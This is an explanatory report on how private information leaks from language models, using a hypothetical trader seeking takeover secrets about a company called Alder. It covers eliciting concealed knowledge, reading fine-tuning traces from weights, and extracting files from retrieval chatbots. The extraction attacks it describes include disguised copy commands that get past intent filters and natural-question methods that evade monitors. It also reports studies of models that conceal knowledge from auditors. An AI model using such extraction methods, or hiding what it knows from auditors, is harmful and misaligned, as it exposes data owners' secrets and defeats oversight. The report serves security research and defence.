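An ordinary chat window does not let a user write the start of the model's reply, but some developer interfaces do, and so does any open model run on the user's own computer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied Qwen3 models, whose developer had trained them to conceal correct information about politically sensitive topics. Writing the start of the reply also worked well for drawing out that information, as did few-shot prompting, which puts sample questions and answers in the prompt. Anyone who can type a long message can try few-shot prompting.

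Outsiders will not always be able to find out what a model knows. *Seamless Deception* (2026) found that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. It concludes that auditors cannot reliably detect concealment through queries alone and should have access to the model's weights.

### What someone with the weights could find

A model's weights can reveal what a company trained it on even if that information never appears in the model's output. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and recorded each model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations,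 δ = h_ft − h_base.

They then translated δ into related words, or added a multiple of it to the activations as the fine-tuned model wrote. With this addition, a model trained on false baking facts responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something close to a baking manual. An agent built on GPT-5 was given these results and allowed to put five prompts to both models. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases and specific details in 30%. With 50 prompts but no activation results, it identified the subject in 39% of cases and details in 1%.

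This requires the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned one, so an outside user of a hosted model cannot do it. A contractor who handles the files could, as could a thief who copies Alder's LoRA adapter and downloads the open base model. If the training files concern a takeover, their broad subject may be most of what a trader wants to know. However, the traces faded when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. With one web document added for every training document, the agents on average identified the broad subject at most. A model trained on files from all of Alder's departments should therefore reveal less than one trained only on the deal team's files.

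### Why exact matching undercounts

A common test for near-copies counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. The similarity score is 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer text), and researchers often treat anything above 0.9 as memorized. If the original text is "The board has accepted $42 a share", an output that changes the price to "$24" scores 0.94 and counts as memorized, although the price is badly wrong. The output "Directors will sell for forty-two dollars" reveals the correct price but scores too low to count.

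In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data, only the markers that open a user's turn and let it write the rest. They then searched its instruction-training data for the closest example. Edit-based scores, which compare wording, suggested that the model had reproduced almost nothing. The researchers found at least ten times as much when they compared embeddings, which reflect meaning. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question, its answer and its working, but changed some of the wrong options. The similarity score for that pair was 0.986 by embedding and 0.699 by edits.

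Their attack applies only to open models, because the operators of closed ones control the markers. The measurement problem applies to both, and a test can also overstate how much a model leaks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts a question as recovered if its meaning matches, even when the numbers differ. That is reasonable for exam questions but not for a takeover price. A test for inside information would have to check each fact separately, such as the existence of a deal, its price and its timing.

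Blocking quotations may not stop paraphrases. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that reduced exact copying in Pythia-2.8B, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning without being identical rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The measure could not show how many of those outputs came from training and how many were merely similar.

### Telling a leak from an invention

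Researchers can check a model's answer against the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), for example, counts an email address as leaked only if it matches one of 86,689 known addresses, because models also make up plausible ones. An outside user has no such list, and a correct answer may be a lucky guess, as with the Alder price. Szep and colleagues even found that a model produced fewer correct personal details in total after fine-tuning on a small set of pathology records.

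Token probabilities helped confirm phone numbers in the Enron experiments, but they are less useful for paraphrased facts. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports that tests for whether a text was in the training data became much less accurate when the model had trained on a paraphrase of it. Models trained on paraphrases still learned the content, scoring 52.8 on average for knowledge of the material, compared with 49.5 after training on the original wording and 47.8 before fine-tuning.

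A model's confidence is also weak evidence that its answer is true. Slocum and colleagues' models defended false facts through four rounds of debate and cited supporting details. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a single planted fact also made it worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. Models trained this way tend to invent evidence for the planted fact. An answer about Alder could therefore be right about the deal and wrong about the buyer, the price and the date. If the deal collapsed after the fine-tuning, the model could still describe it as live.

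This uncertainty lowers the value of the tip. Suppose that one in 100 companies like Alder has secretly agreed to a takeover. Suppose also that hints of a takeover appear in 60% of a fine-tuned model's answers when its training files contain a deal, and in 5% when they don't. The chance that a hint reflects a real deal is then (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 11%. If a share is worth 30 + 12p dollars, as before, the hint makes it worth about $31.30 to the user. If hints of non-existent deals appeared only 0.5% of the time, the chance would be about 55% and the share would be worth about $36.60.

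Asking about similar companies can help a user check a price and also estimate that false-alarm rate. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends that researchers use the same kind of control by comparing training text with similar text that the model never trained on. A takeover hint that appears for Alder but for none of 50 similar companies is much stronger evidence than the same hint on its own.

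## Chatbots that search private files: extraction from retrieval systems

A fine-tuned model can give an outsider, at best, an uncertain version of what was in the Alder memo. A retrieval system can add the memo itself to the model's input when the outsider asks a question. In March 2024, researchers extracted text from the private files of all 25 customized chatbots they tried, using at most two queries each.

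### From document to prompt

The software first splits each document into passages, called chunks. The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens and lets neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence cut off in one chunk usually appears whole in the next or previous one. Other systems split only at the ends of sentences or keep each email as a single chunk. A 12-page board memo might become 25 chunks, with the $42 price in only one or two.

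An embedding model then turns each chunk into its embedding, a vector that is often several hundred numbers long, for the index. The software scores each chunk d against the question q, usually by cosine similarity:

s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

E(q) and E(d) are the vectors for the question and the chunk. The top of the fraction is the sum of their products, number by number, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The software keeps the k highest-scoring chunks.

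Many systems then use a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each retrieved chunk more carefully. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up in which the search finds 16 chunks and the reranker keeps four. The software pastes the selected chunks into the prompt, along with the question and the deployer's instructions.

### How an ordinary question reaches the memo

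Suppose Alder connects the chatbot on its website to a shared folder that contains the merger memo. A visitor asks whether Alder will still be independent next year. To keep the arithmetic short, each text in this example has a vector of two numbers: (0.8, 0.6) for the question, (0.6, 0.8) for the memo, (1, 0) for last year's annual report and (−0.6, 0.8) for the holiday policy. All four vectors have length 1, so the scores are 0.96 for the memo, 0.80 for the annual report and 0 for the holiday policy. If k is 2, the memo and the annual report go into the prompt.

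The formula does not account for who is asking, so Alder's finance chief and a stranger who asked the same question would get the same two documents unless the software excluded the memo from the stranger's search. Microsoft 365 Copilot is designed to exclude files that a user does not have permission to open.

The model might ignore the memo or write that the board has accepted $42 a share. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives a medical example of a leak without an attack, in which someone asks an assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy and the answer includes details of an identifiable patient. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, lists both failures of internal access control and external exposure as causes of leaks. The experiments below all involve deliberate extraction, so their rates don't show how often an innocent question would expose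 private information.

### Getting a model to repeat its context

An extraction query typically combines text on some subject, which steers the search towards certain chunks, with an instruction to output whatever the search found. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, tried this on laboratory systems built from ten open models and 1,165 Wikipedia articles, about 1.57 million words. They chose articles created after November 1, 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They used 230 questions from an older public collection as the steering text, so the attacker did not need to know what was in the store.

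They measured copying with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Out of 100, the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 scored 80, the 70-billion version scored 90 and Qwen1.5-72B scored 99. The lowest score was 46. In a comparison of four models, the versions trained to follow instructions scored 66 points higher on average than the base versions. A company can hardly avoid this copying by choosing a model that is worse at following instructions, because following them is most of what it wants an assistant to do.

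Telling the model not to repeat its context barely helped. With Llama 3 8B, the share of text that the researchers could reconstruct fell from 88.9% to 87.6%. They then changed how the model encodes the position of text, so that it treated the documents and the user's query as one group, separate from the deployer's instructions. This change alone reduced the share to 58.0%, and using both measures together reduced it to 52.3%.

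### Customized GPTs and other real products

Qi, Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial product, OpenAI's GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and uploaded files and can publish in a store. The researchers picked 25 GPTs from fields including law, finance and medicine. Plain requests to repeat the context failed, so they wrote queries aimed at the product's built-in file search. Seventeen GPTs leaked file text on the first query and the other eight on the second, at about 750 words per query.

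They next tried to recover whole collections with 100 queries each. They got 41.7% of a 77,000-word novel from one GPT and 3.2% of the 1.57 million words of Wikipedia text from another, which they had built themselves. The Wikipedia text they recovered came to roughly 50,000 words, compared with 32,000 from the novel. A trader would need only one passage and could make every query about takeovers. ChatGPT may also have recited some of the novel from its training data, which probably included the book.

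Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback-Guided Extraction of Knowledge Base from Retrieval-Augmented LLM Applications*, automated the process by using the text they had already extracted to write the next query. They recovered more than 70% of the files behind applications that had basic protections switched on, both on OpenAI's GPT platform and on Coze, a similar service from ByteDance.

Files also leaked by routes other than the chatbot's answers. Shen, Shen and colleagues (*When GPT Spills the Tea*, 2025) collected the public descriptions of 651,022 GPTs in July 2024, of which 154,870 had files attached. In the sample they examined more closely, the service sent the full text of 55% of the files to the user's browser in background traffic, even if the user had typed only a space. They also tried to download the original files from 450 randomly chosen GPTs. They succeeded with 284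 of the 296 that had OpenAI's code-running tool switched on, and with none of the 154 that did not. The platform stopped outsiders from downloading an original file but not a copy that the tool had made. The researchers reported the flaws to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report.

The files they obtained included what they describe as internal annual information forms from a listed company worth about $400 million. This is the closest any of these experiments came to inside information, but it is unclear whether the forms held anything the market didn't know, because Canadian listed companies publish a document with that name.

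Some builders had told their GPTs never to reveal the files. Shen and colleagues tested three such instructions and found that the results depended on the builder's other instructions. One prevented every download on its own but none when combined with other instructions.

The data store behind a chatbot can also leak without an attacker going through the model. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent run by the security company CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, through an ordinary database flaw. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the agent gained access to 3.68 million document chunks and 46.5 million chat messages, on subjects that included mergers. McKinsey says in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) that it fixed the flaw within hours and found no evidence that the researcher or any other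 unauthorized party had accessed client data. A retrieval index is in effect a copy of the company's files, so it needs the same protection as the originals.

### The February 2026 benchmark of attacks and defences

Early studies used different models, files and scores, which made their results hard to compare. In February 2026, Qi, Sahu and colleagues posted *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, which tests six attacks against four main defences under the same conditions. They used only laboratory systems, with files drawn from Enron email, medical conversations, Harry Potter questions and answers, and a Pokémon encyclopedia. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models wrote the answers.

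The benchmark gives searching and copying separate scores. The search score is the number of distinct target items that an attack retrieves, divided by the total number of items retrieved. If 100 queries return two items each and only 50 of the 200 are distinct, the score is 25%. The table gives averages over the four collections, first with no defence and then with a defence that discards items whose similarity to the query is below a threshold.

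| How the attack chooses its next query | No defence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random sentences written by a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Text matched to random points in the embedding space | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| Text matched to points far from anything already extracted (DGEA) | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| New subjects, alternating with continuations of extracted text (CopyBreak) | 26.5% | 22.4% |
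| Ordinary-looking questions (IKEA) | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The score in the last row rises under the threshold, probably because it is divided by the number of items retrieved, which the threshold reduces. The increase doesn't mean that the attacker got more text.

DGEA had the best score without a defence, but it did well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the target. An outsider would rarely know which model the target used. CopyBreak and IKEA write natural language, and their performance hardly depended on whether the models matched. All six attacks improved when the researchers made each new query differ from both earlier queries and the extracted text. The random-point attack, for example, rose from 56.9% to 71.8%.

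At the copying stage, the two OpenAI models reproduced more than the open models when the query included an explicit command. Detailed, multi-step commands worked best, while commands to disregard earlier instructions worked worst because they often triggered the models' built-in refusals. Among storage formats, fixed-length chunks leaked the least private information per token, and triplets, which reduce a document to short statements linking two things, leaked the most. A triplet such as "Alder – agreed sale price – $42" has no surrounding text to dilute the private information.

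The four defences act at different stages:

- **Query blocking** uses a language model to reject requests that look like extraction attempts. It stopped most queries from every attack except IKEA, whose questions contain no command to copy.
- **The threshold** worked best against the attacks that produce unnatural text. Their similarity scores clustered around 0.2, while those of CopyBreak and IKEA clustered around 0.4. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 or higher stopped nearly everything, but the system then missed many of the documents that legitimate users needed.
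- **A standing instruction** not to reveal raw or private text reduced copying by most attacks. IKEA again did better than the rest.
- **Summarizing**, in which the model must condense what it found and include only what the question requires, reduced copying by all six attacks. In a follow-up test on Vietnamese medical text, the copying score for random tokens fell from 100 to about 4. On Chinese text it fell only from 61 to 36.

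Qi, Sahu and colleagues also tried SAGE, which replaces the collection with a rewritten version before anyone can search it. SAGE made answers less similar to the original text than summarizing or the standing instruction did, but the researchers tested it only on the two smallest collections because of the cost. They estimated that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would take 22.6 billion tokens and more than ten days, and would cost about $6,100.

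The money would be trivial compared with the value of a takeover secret, but the time would not suit Alder, whose deal becomes public in nine days. A more basic problem is that SAGE is supposed to preserve the meaning of the documents, so a rewritten memo would still include the fact that Alder has agreed to a sale at $42, and a summary easily could too. The benchmark's copying scores measure how closely an answer resembles the stored text, so a defence can score well while still letting the one important fact through.

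### Ordinary-looking questions

Wang and colleagues introduced the IKEA attack in 2025 to test whether filters for suspicious requests and copied text are enough to prevent extraction. The attack starts from the system's general subject, which is usually public. A language model lists related concepts and writes a natural question about each one. The attack then avoids concepts close to any that led to a refusal or an irrelevant reply. After a useful answer, it picks a new concept that is still near that answer but as far as possible from the last question. It gradually covers more of the collection without ever asking for a document.

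The researchers ran 256 rounds against laboratory systems. The input filters combined an intent classifier, a keyword filter and a defensive instruction. The output filter blocked any answer whose ROUGE-L overlap with the stored text exceeded 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. The table gives results for a collection of about 14,000 legal contracts, searched by a system built on Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is the number of different documents extracted, as a share of the maximum the queries could have returned.

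| Attack | No defence | Input filters | Copied-text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Thief | 11% | 0% | 8% |
| DGEA | 7% | 0% | 6% |
| Pirates of the RAG | 14% | 0% | 6% |
| IKEA | 58% | 58% | 57% |

With four documents per question, 58% would be about 590 different contracts. The answers' exact-word overlap with the contracts was low, at about 0.13, but their similarity in meaning was 0.63.

Monitoring did little better. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors, one trained on sequences of queries and one that looks for shifts in meaning. With false alarms allowed for 10% of normal users, the detectors caught 24% and 11% of the IKEA activity, compared with at least 99% for two older attacks. Another defence replaced a tenth of the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. On the Pokémon collection, this cut IKEA's yield from 61% to 13%, but it also cut the system's accuracy on multiple-choice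 questions from 94% to zero.

Extracted text can be similar in meaning to the original and still miss specific facts. The researchers built a substitute chatbot from text that the IKEA attack had extracted from a Pokémon collection protected by input filters. It answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the original system scored 92% in a separate test with the same filters. Substitutes built using two older attacks scored zero.

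Other teams have also had less success with IKEA. Its search score in the February benchmark was 24.5%, well below DGEA's. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that it extracted 15.4% of the possible maximum from Enron email with GPT-5.1. They counted a chunk as leaked only if the output overlapped heavily with its wording, so they would have missed many paraphrases. Missed paraphrases can't explain the low benchmark score, because the search score doesn't depend on how the model words its answer. The size of the threat is therefore uncertain, but a filter that looks for copied text still can't catch a secret that the model has reworded.

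### Newer models and attacks

More capable models have not solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks, with 200 queries each, on laboratory systems that used models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The best attack on Enron email leaked 88.3% of the possible maximum with Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2% with GPT-5.1. With DeepSeek-V3, the same attack leaked only 6.8%, but a different one leaked 64.4%. The tested models that followed instructions better tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58).

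They also found that total leakage was close to the product of two rates: how much new material the queries reach and how often the model complies with the command to copy. For the best attack on GPT-5.1, these rates were 85.7% and 99.0%. Their product is 84.8%, close to the observed leakage of 83.2%. If either rate is near zero, little leaks. One attack on DeepSeek-V3 reached 85.7% of the possible material but leaked only 0.1% because the model almost never complied.

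An intent filter exploits this by blocking the command. In a test on financial questions and answers, it cut leakage from most known attacks to below 1%. The researchers then disguised the command as part of a harmless reasoning task, and leakage reached up to 59.6% with the filter on. Adding a filter for copied output lowered that maximum to 30.0%.

*RAG-CT* (2026) describes a detector that examines statistical features of incoming queries. It cut the success rate of two basic injection attacks from above 80% to zero, and of two more advanced ones to below 10%. All four attacks rely on explicit commands to copy text, so the result is little evidence of how the detector handles ordinary questions. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that makes new queries by swapping words in passages it has already extracted, without using a language model. It recovered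 up to 96.9% of a collection within a fixed number of queries. Against systems that moderated both queries and answers, it was the strongest attack on four of five targets and extracted between 50.7% and 96.3%.

### How the risk differs from fine-tuning

Attackers extracted secrets from fine-tuned models most reliably when the training set repeated the secrets and the attackers knew the text just before them. A retrieval system can reveal the memo from a single copy, in response to a question on roughly the right subject. It can do so within minutes of someone saving the memo, once the software has indexed the file, whereas a fine-tuned model can't reveal anything Alder wrote after the training set was assembled.

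Retrieved text is also more useful to a trader than what a fine-tuned model produces. A fine-tuned model may mix up the $36, $39 and $42 bids, while a passage from the memo would probably show which came last and when the board accepted it. The trader still has to check that the chatbot hasn't made something up. When Shen and colleagues asked GPTs to list their files and checked the names against the real ones, accuracy was 84% with the code-running tool on and 65% with it off, partly because some GPTs made up files.

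Retrieval lets the company remove the document later. Qi, Zhang and colleagues note that this is one attraction of retrieval, which keeps sensitive text in a separate store, outside the weights. Deleting the memo doesn't help if a visitor has already learned the price. But if the system logs which passages went into each prompt, Alder can at least find out which conversations included text from the memo.

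## Secrets in the prompt that shape harmless answers

Some conversations in such a log may never mention the deal. A visitor might ask for a short history of Alder, the software might retrieve the memo along with older documents, and the model might correctly leave the memo out of its answer. The memo can still affect what the model writes, because the probability of each token depends on everything in the context window. Two studies from 2026 found that an observer can sometimes work out a secret from text that never states it.

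An earlier paper, *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024), described the same effect with details that weren't secret, and called it semantic leakage. Given the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o added "school bus driver". The researchers compared completions written with and without the irrelevant detail, and counted how often the one written with it was closer to the detail in meaning. If the detail had no effect, the result would be 50%. All 13 models scored higher, and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%, depending on the measure of similarity. Llama models trained to follow instructions tended to leak more than the base versions.

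### Stories written around a secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether instructions can prevent this. They put one of 15 words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", in a model's prompt and told the model not to mention, refer to or hint at it. The model then wrote a story of about 450 words on any subject. A second copy of the model received two stories, written with different secret words, and had to decide which one went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a harder test, the guesser saw one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word, with no list to choose from.

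None of the stories contained the secret word, but when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. The table shows how often the choice between two stories was correct under each of two instructions. The last column shows the results of the harder test when the instruction was not to reveal the word.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid anything associated with it | Exact word named, out of 30 |
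|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

Five of the seven models clearly leaked under the ordinary instruction. Holtzman and West count the other two as leaking as well, because a score reliably below 50% also means that the secret influenced the story. That conclusion is less secure, because a few odd stories could produce a score of 42% or 45%. The 15 words give 105 pairs of stories, and the researchers tested each pair four times, so each story appears in 56 of a model's 420 comparisons. When Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 read GPT-5.4's stories, they were right 43% and 50% of the time, so there is little sign that another reader could infer the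 secret from them. But Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did (78%).

### When hiding gives the secret away

The stronger instruction told each model to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with the secret. Every model except DeepSeek then scored well below 50%, because the avoidance left a pattern. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast, so the other story in a pair usually looked like the better match for "patience". An observer who knows about the instruction can reverse each guess, which would turn GPT-5.4's 8.8% into 91.2%.

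Exploiting this is harder for someone unsure of the instruction, because the same story would be evidence for the secret under one instruction and against it under the other. Holtzman and West also told the guessers to look for conspicuous absences, which raised the score to 59.5% for Opus and 69.8% for Grok 4, but the other models they tested this way stayed below 50%.

The stronger instruction did cut correct guesses of the exact word from 45 out of 210 to two. It therefore protects a secret much better against someone with no idea what it is than against someone with a particular suspicion, such as a trader who wonders whether Alder is for sale.

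Under the stronger instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was, but when the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Anyone who had read the other stories could have picked that one out.

Companies have long had the same problem with their spokespeople. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the argument that saying "no comment" amounts to admitting that merger talks are under way. It accepted that this may be true if the company truthfully denies rumours whenever there are no talks. Alder's chatbot would reveal the deal in the same way if it normally said it knew of none, then began refusing to answer on the day someone saved the memo.

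### Model size and room to choose

Small models did not leak in this test. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable effect, while the 70-billion version scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 models scored 59% at 4 billion weights and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep better track of their instructions over a long text and write more varied stories. That would give a secret more chances to influence which of two equally suitable subjects the model chooses.

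Short jokes did not leak the secrets, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so that joke could not reveal which of the 11 it had been given. Jokes of about 450 words, with a long set-up, did leak secrets for some models, including Sonnet (72%) and DeepSeek (70%). In five-paragraph essays on any subject, only Llama 4 clearly leaked secrets (71%). For example, it wrote one essay about live music when the secret was "violin".

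Most business questions leave a model less room than a story does, and a question about Alder's revenue last year has only one right answer. But if a user asks for five reasons to invest in Alder, the memo could influence which five the model picks. When Holtzman and West moved the secret from the standing instructions to the user's message, every model's score rose, and DeepSeek's went from 78% to 94%. Retrieval software that pastes passages next to the user's question might have a similar effect. However, a real prompt holds far more than one word and a short task, and the researchers think the extra material might mask the secret, though they did not test this.

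### Numbers recovered from unrelated answers

The guessers in the story test had no practice at reading a particular model's writing. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a decoder for each of eight commercial models. They define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger picks a context, c, that contains a secret, and keeps it hidden.
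2. The attacker sends k permitted prompts and reads the answers. In these experiments, none of the prompts asks for the secret.
3. The attacker guesses whether some statement about the context is true, such as "this user's stored memories include a pregnancy". If φ(c) is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, the attacker wins by guessing φ(c).

The attacker first queries the public version of the same model with invented secrets. Knowing which secret was used for each answer, the attacker can estimate P(r | p, b), the probability of answer r to prompt p when the statement is true (b = 1) or false (b = 0). During the game, the attacker multiplies these probabilities over all the answers received, once for each value of b, and chooses the value with the larger product. The attack needs only the text of the answers, not token probabilities or model weights.

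In the main experiment, the researchers told each model to protect a random number with one, two, four or eight digits. All eight models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then made unrelated requests, such as for a list of 20 random numbers, and the decoder chose among the ten possible values for each digit of the protected number.

To measure what the decoder had learned, Fairoze and colleagues used channel entropy, the uncertainty about the secret that remains after decoding. If the decoder gives the true digit in position i a probability of qᵢ, then

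channel entropy = Σᵢ average of (−log₂ qᵢ)

where the average runs over the test secrets and the sum over the digit positions. A decoder that has learned nothing gives every digit a probability of 10%, which costs 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit number. A decoder that is always certain and always right scores zero. For two-digit secrets, the best scores were 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6. The decoder's best guess could be right every time in both cases, so the higher figure for Opus reflects lower confidence rather than wrong answers.

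Leakage fell as the secret got longer:

- **One digit:** the decoder was always right for six models and 99% right for Grok 4.1 Fast. For GPT-5.4 nano it was right 37% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.
- **Two digits:** it recovered the whole number every time from Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- **Four digits:** it recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro.
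- **Eight digits:** the best result was 41% of individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading digit was much easier to recover than the rest.

Each figure is the best result across many kinds of request and several decoders. In the two-digit test, every number had also appeared in the decoder's training data, though a real attacker could likewise train a decoder on all 100 possible numbers. In the four-digit test, only five of the 98 numbers had appeared in training, so the decoder had learned something that applied to numbers it hadn't seen.

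Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano resisted the attack. Neither leaked more than chance with secrets of four or more digits. With two-digit secrets, their channel entropies were 6.52 and 6.62 bits, which means the decoder learned almost nothing. The full GPT-5.4 did leak. The decoder got 99.5% of the digits right with two-digit secrets, even though the model's stories had revealed so little in the other study. An untrained reader may therefore miss a signal that a trained decoder would find.

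Requests for lists or grids of numbers produced most of the leakage, while open-ended requests, such as one for a recipe or a trivia quiz, revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. A visitor has little ordinary reason to ask Alder's chatbot for a grid of random numbers.

A separate test used 178 real requests from chatbot users and a one-digit secret. The researchers removed every digit from the answers before decoding them. The decoder identified Opus's secret 61% of the time from the meaning of the remaining text, and GPT-5.4's secret 41% of the time from the length of the answers alone. All six models leaked through something other than digits, but the secret was very small, with only ten possible values.

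### Suppression as a signal

Fairoze and colleagues propose that much of the leakage comes from suppression, in which a model told to protect a value avoids it even where it would be harmless. They measure suppression as 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform). P(secret) is the protected number's share of the numbers of that length that the model writes, and P(uniform) is the share it would have by chance, which is 1% for a two-digit number. If the instructions on Alder's chatbot forbid it to discuss the $42 offer, and "42" then makes up 0.25% of the two-digit numbers in its lists, suppression is 1 − 0.25/1, or 0.75.

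It takes many numbers to notice such a gap. If a model picked uniformly from the 100 two-digit strings, about five of them would be missing from a list of 300 by chance. After 1,000 numbers, a missing "42" would be hard to explain by chance. But models don't pick uniformly. Some numbers are rare in their lists even when nothing is secret, so the attacker first has to learn how often each model normally produces each number.

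Two results support this explanation. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95. When the prompt contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover the protected one but did no better than chance on the others. But suppression does not fully explain leakage. The correlation comes mostly from the difference between models that leak and models that don't, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 although it suppressed the secret slightly less.

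Stricter confidentiality instructions could make the leak worse. With a two-digit secret, the decoder recovered 64% of Opus's digits under a long formal confidentiality policy, 43% under the standard instruction and 5% under a single line asking the model to keep the secret private. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording. These figures come from ten test secrets, and the decoder was trained only on the standard wording, which may account for part of the drop under the single-line request.

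*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) later found the reverse. The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. Their attacker has the model's weights, so no training is necessary. The attacker inserts each candidate PIN into the prompt, computes how probable the observed lists would be, and keeps the PIN that makes them most probable. From a single list, the attacker identified which of four PINs was in the prompt, or that there was none, 79% of the time under the basic instruction, compared with 20% by chance. Telling the model to act as if no password existed lowered this to 50%, and warning it of an audit for leaks lowered it to 44%.

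The difference may come from the instructions. Bhardwaj and colleagues told the model not to let the password influence its numbers, while the formal policy in the other study listed forbidden ways of disclosing the value. The two teams also used different models, so this is only a guess. Neither team found wording that reliably stopped the leak in every model.

### Personal facts in routine emails

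The test closest to detecting a deal, rather than its price, concerned the personal memories that some assistants store about users. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 15 randomly selected facts from one invented user's profile and asked it to do routine tasks, such as writing an email to a performance review committee. They then used a small language model, trained on similar output, to predict whether a particular fact had been in the prompt.

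The trained model flagged the fact in 64% of cases where it was present and 32% where it was absent. A second model that looked only for explicit mentions flagged it in 8.2% and 2.4% of those cases, respectively. When the researchers adjusted the trained model to have the same 2.4% false alarm rate, it found 14% of the facts that were present. From one email, it correctly detected that the prompt mentioned two books about adoption, although the email did not mention them.

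This is fairly weak evidence about any single fact, and the test covered only one profile. But it suggests that a check for explicit mentions will miss some of private information's influence on ordinary business writing. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* supports this. It reports using a weaker substitute model to help infer hidden context from harmless questions, with success rates of up to 80% on models that handle both images and text.

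### A Bayesian estimate for Alder

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 5% chance that Alder has a secret deal. This would be high for a company picked at random. According to *Merger Activity, Stock Prices, and Measuring Gains from M&A*, buyers acquire about 5% of US public companies in a typical year, and only some of those deals are secret on any given day. But the trader may have noticed several takeovers in Alder's industry.

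The trader then finds a feature of the chatbot's answers that is twice as likely if there is a deal, such as unusual attention to what Alder would be worth to a larger company. Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier calculation for takeover hints, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(feature | deal) / P(feature | no deal)

The old odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Doubling them gives 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. If a share is worth 30 + 12p dollars, as before, the feature adds 54 cents to its value. Five independent features of the same strength would multiply the old odds by 2⁵, or 32. The odds would then be 32 to 19, a probability of about 63%, and the share would be worth almost $7 more than before the trader saw any of the features.

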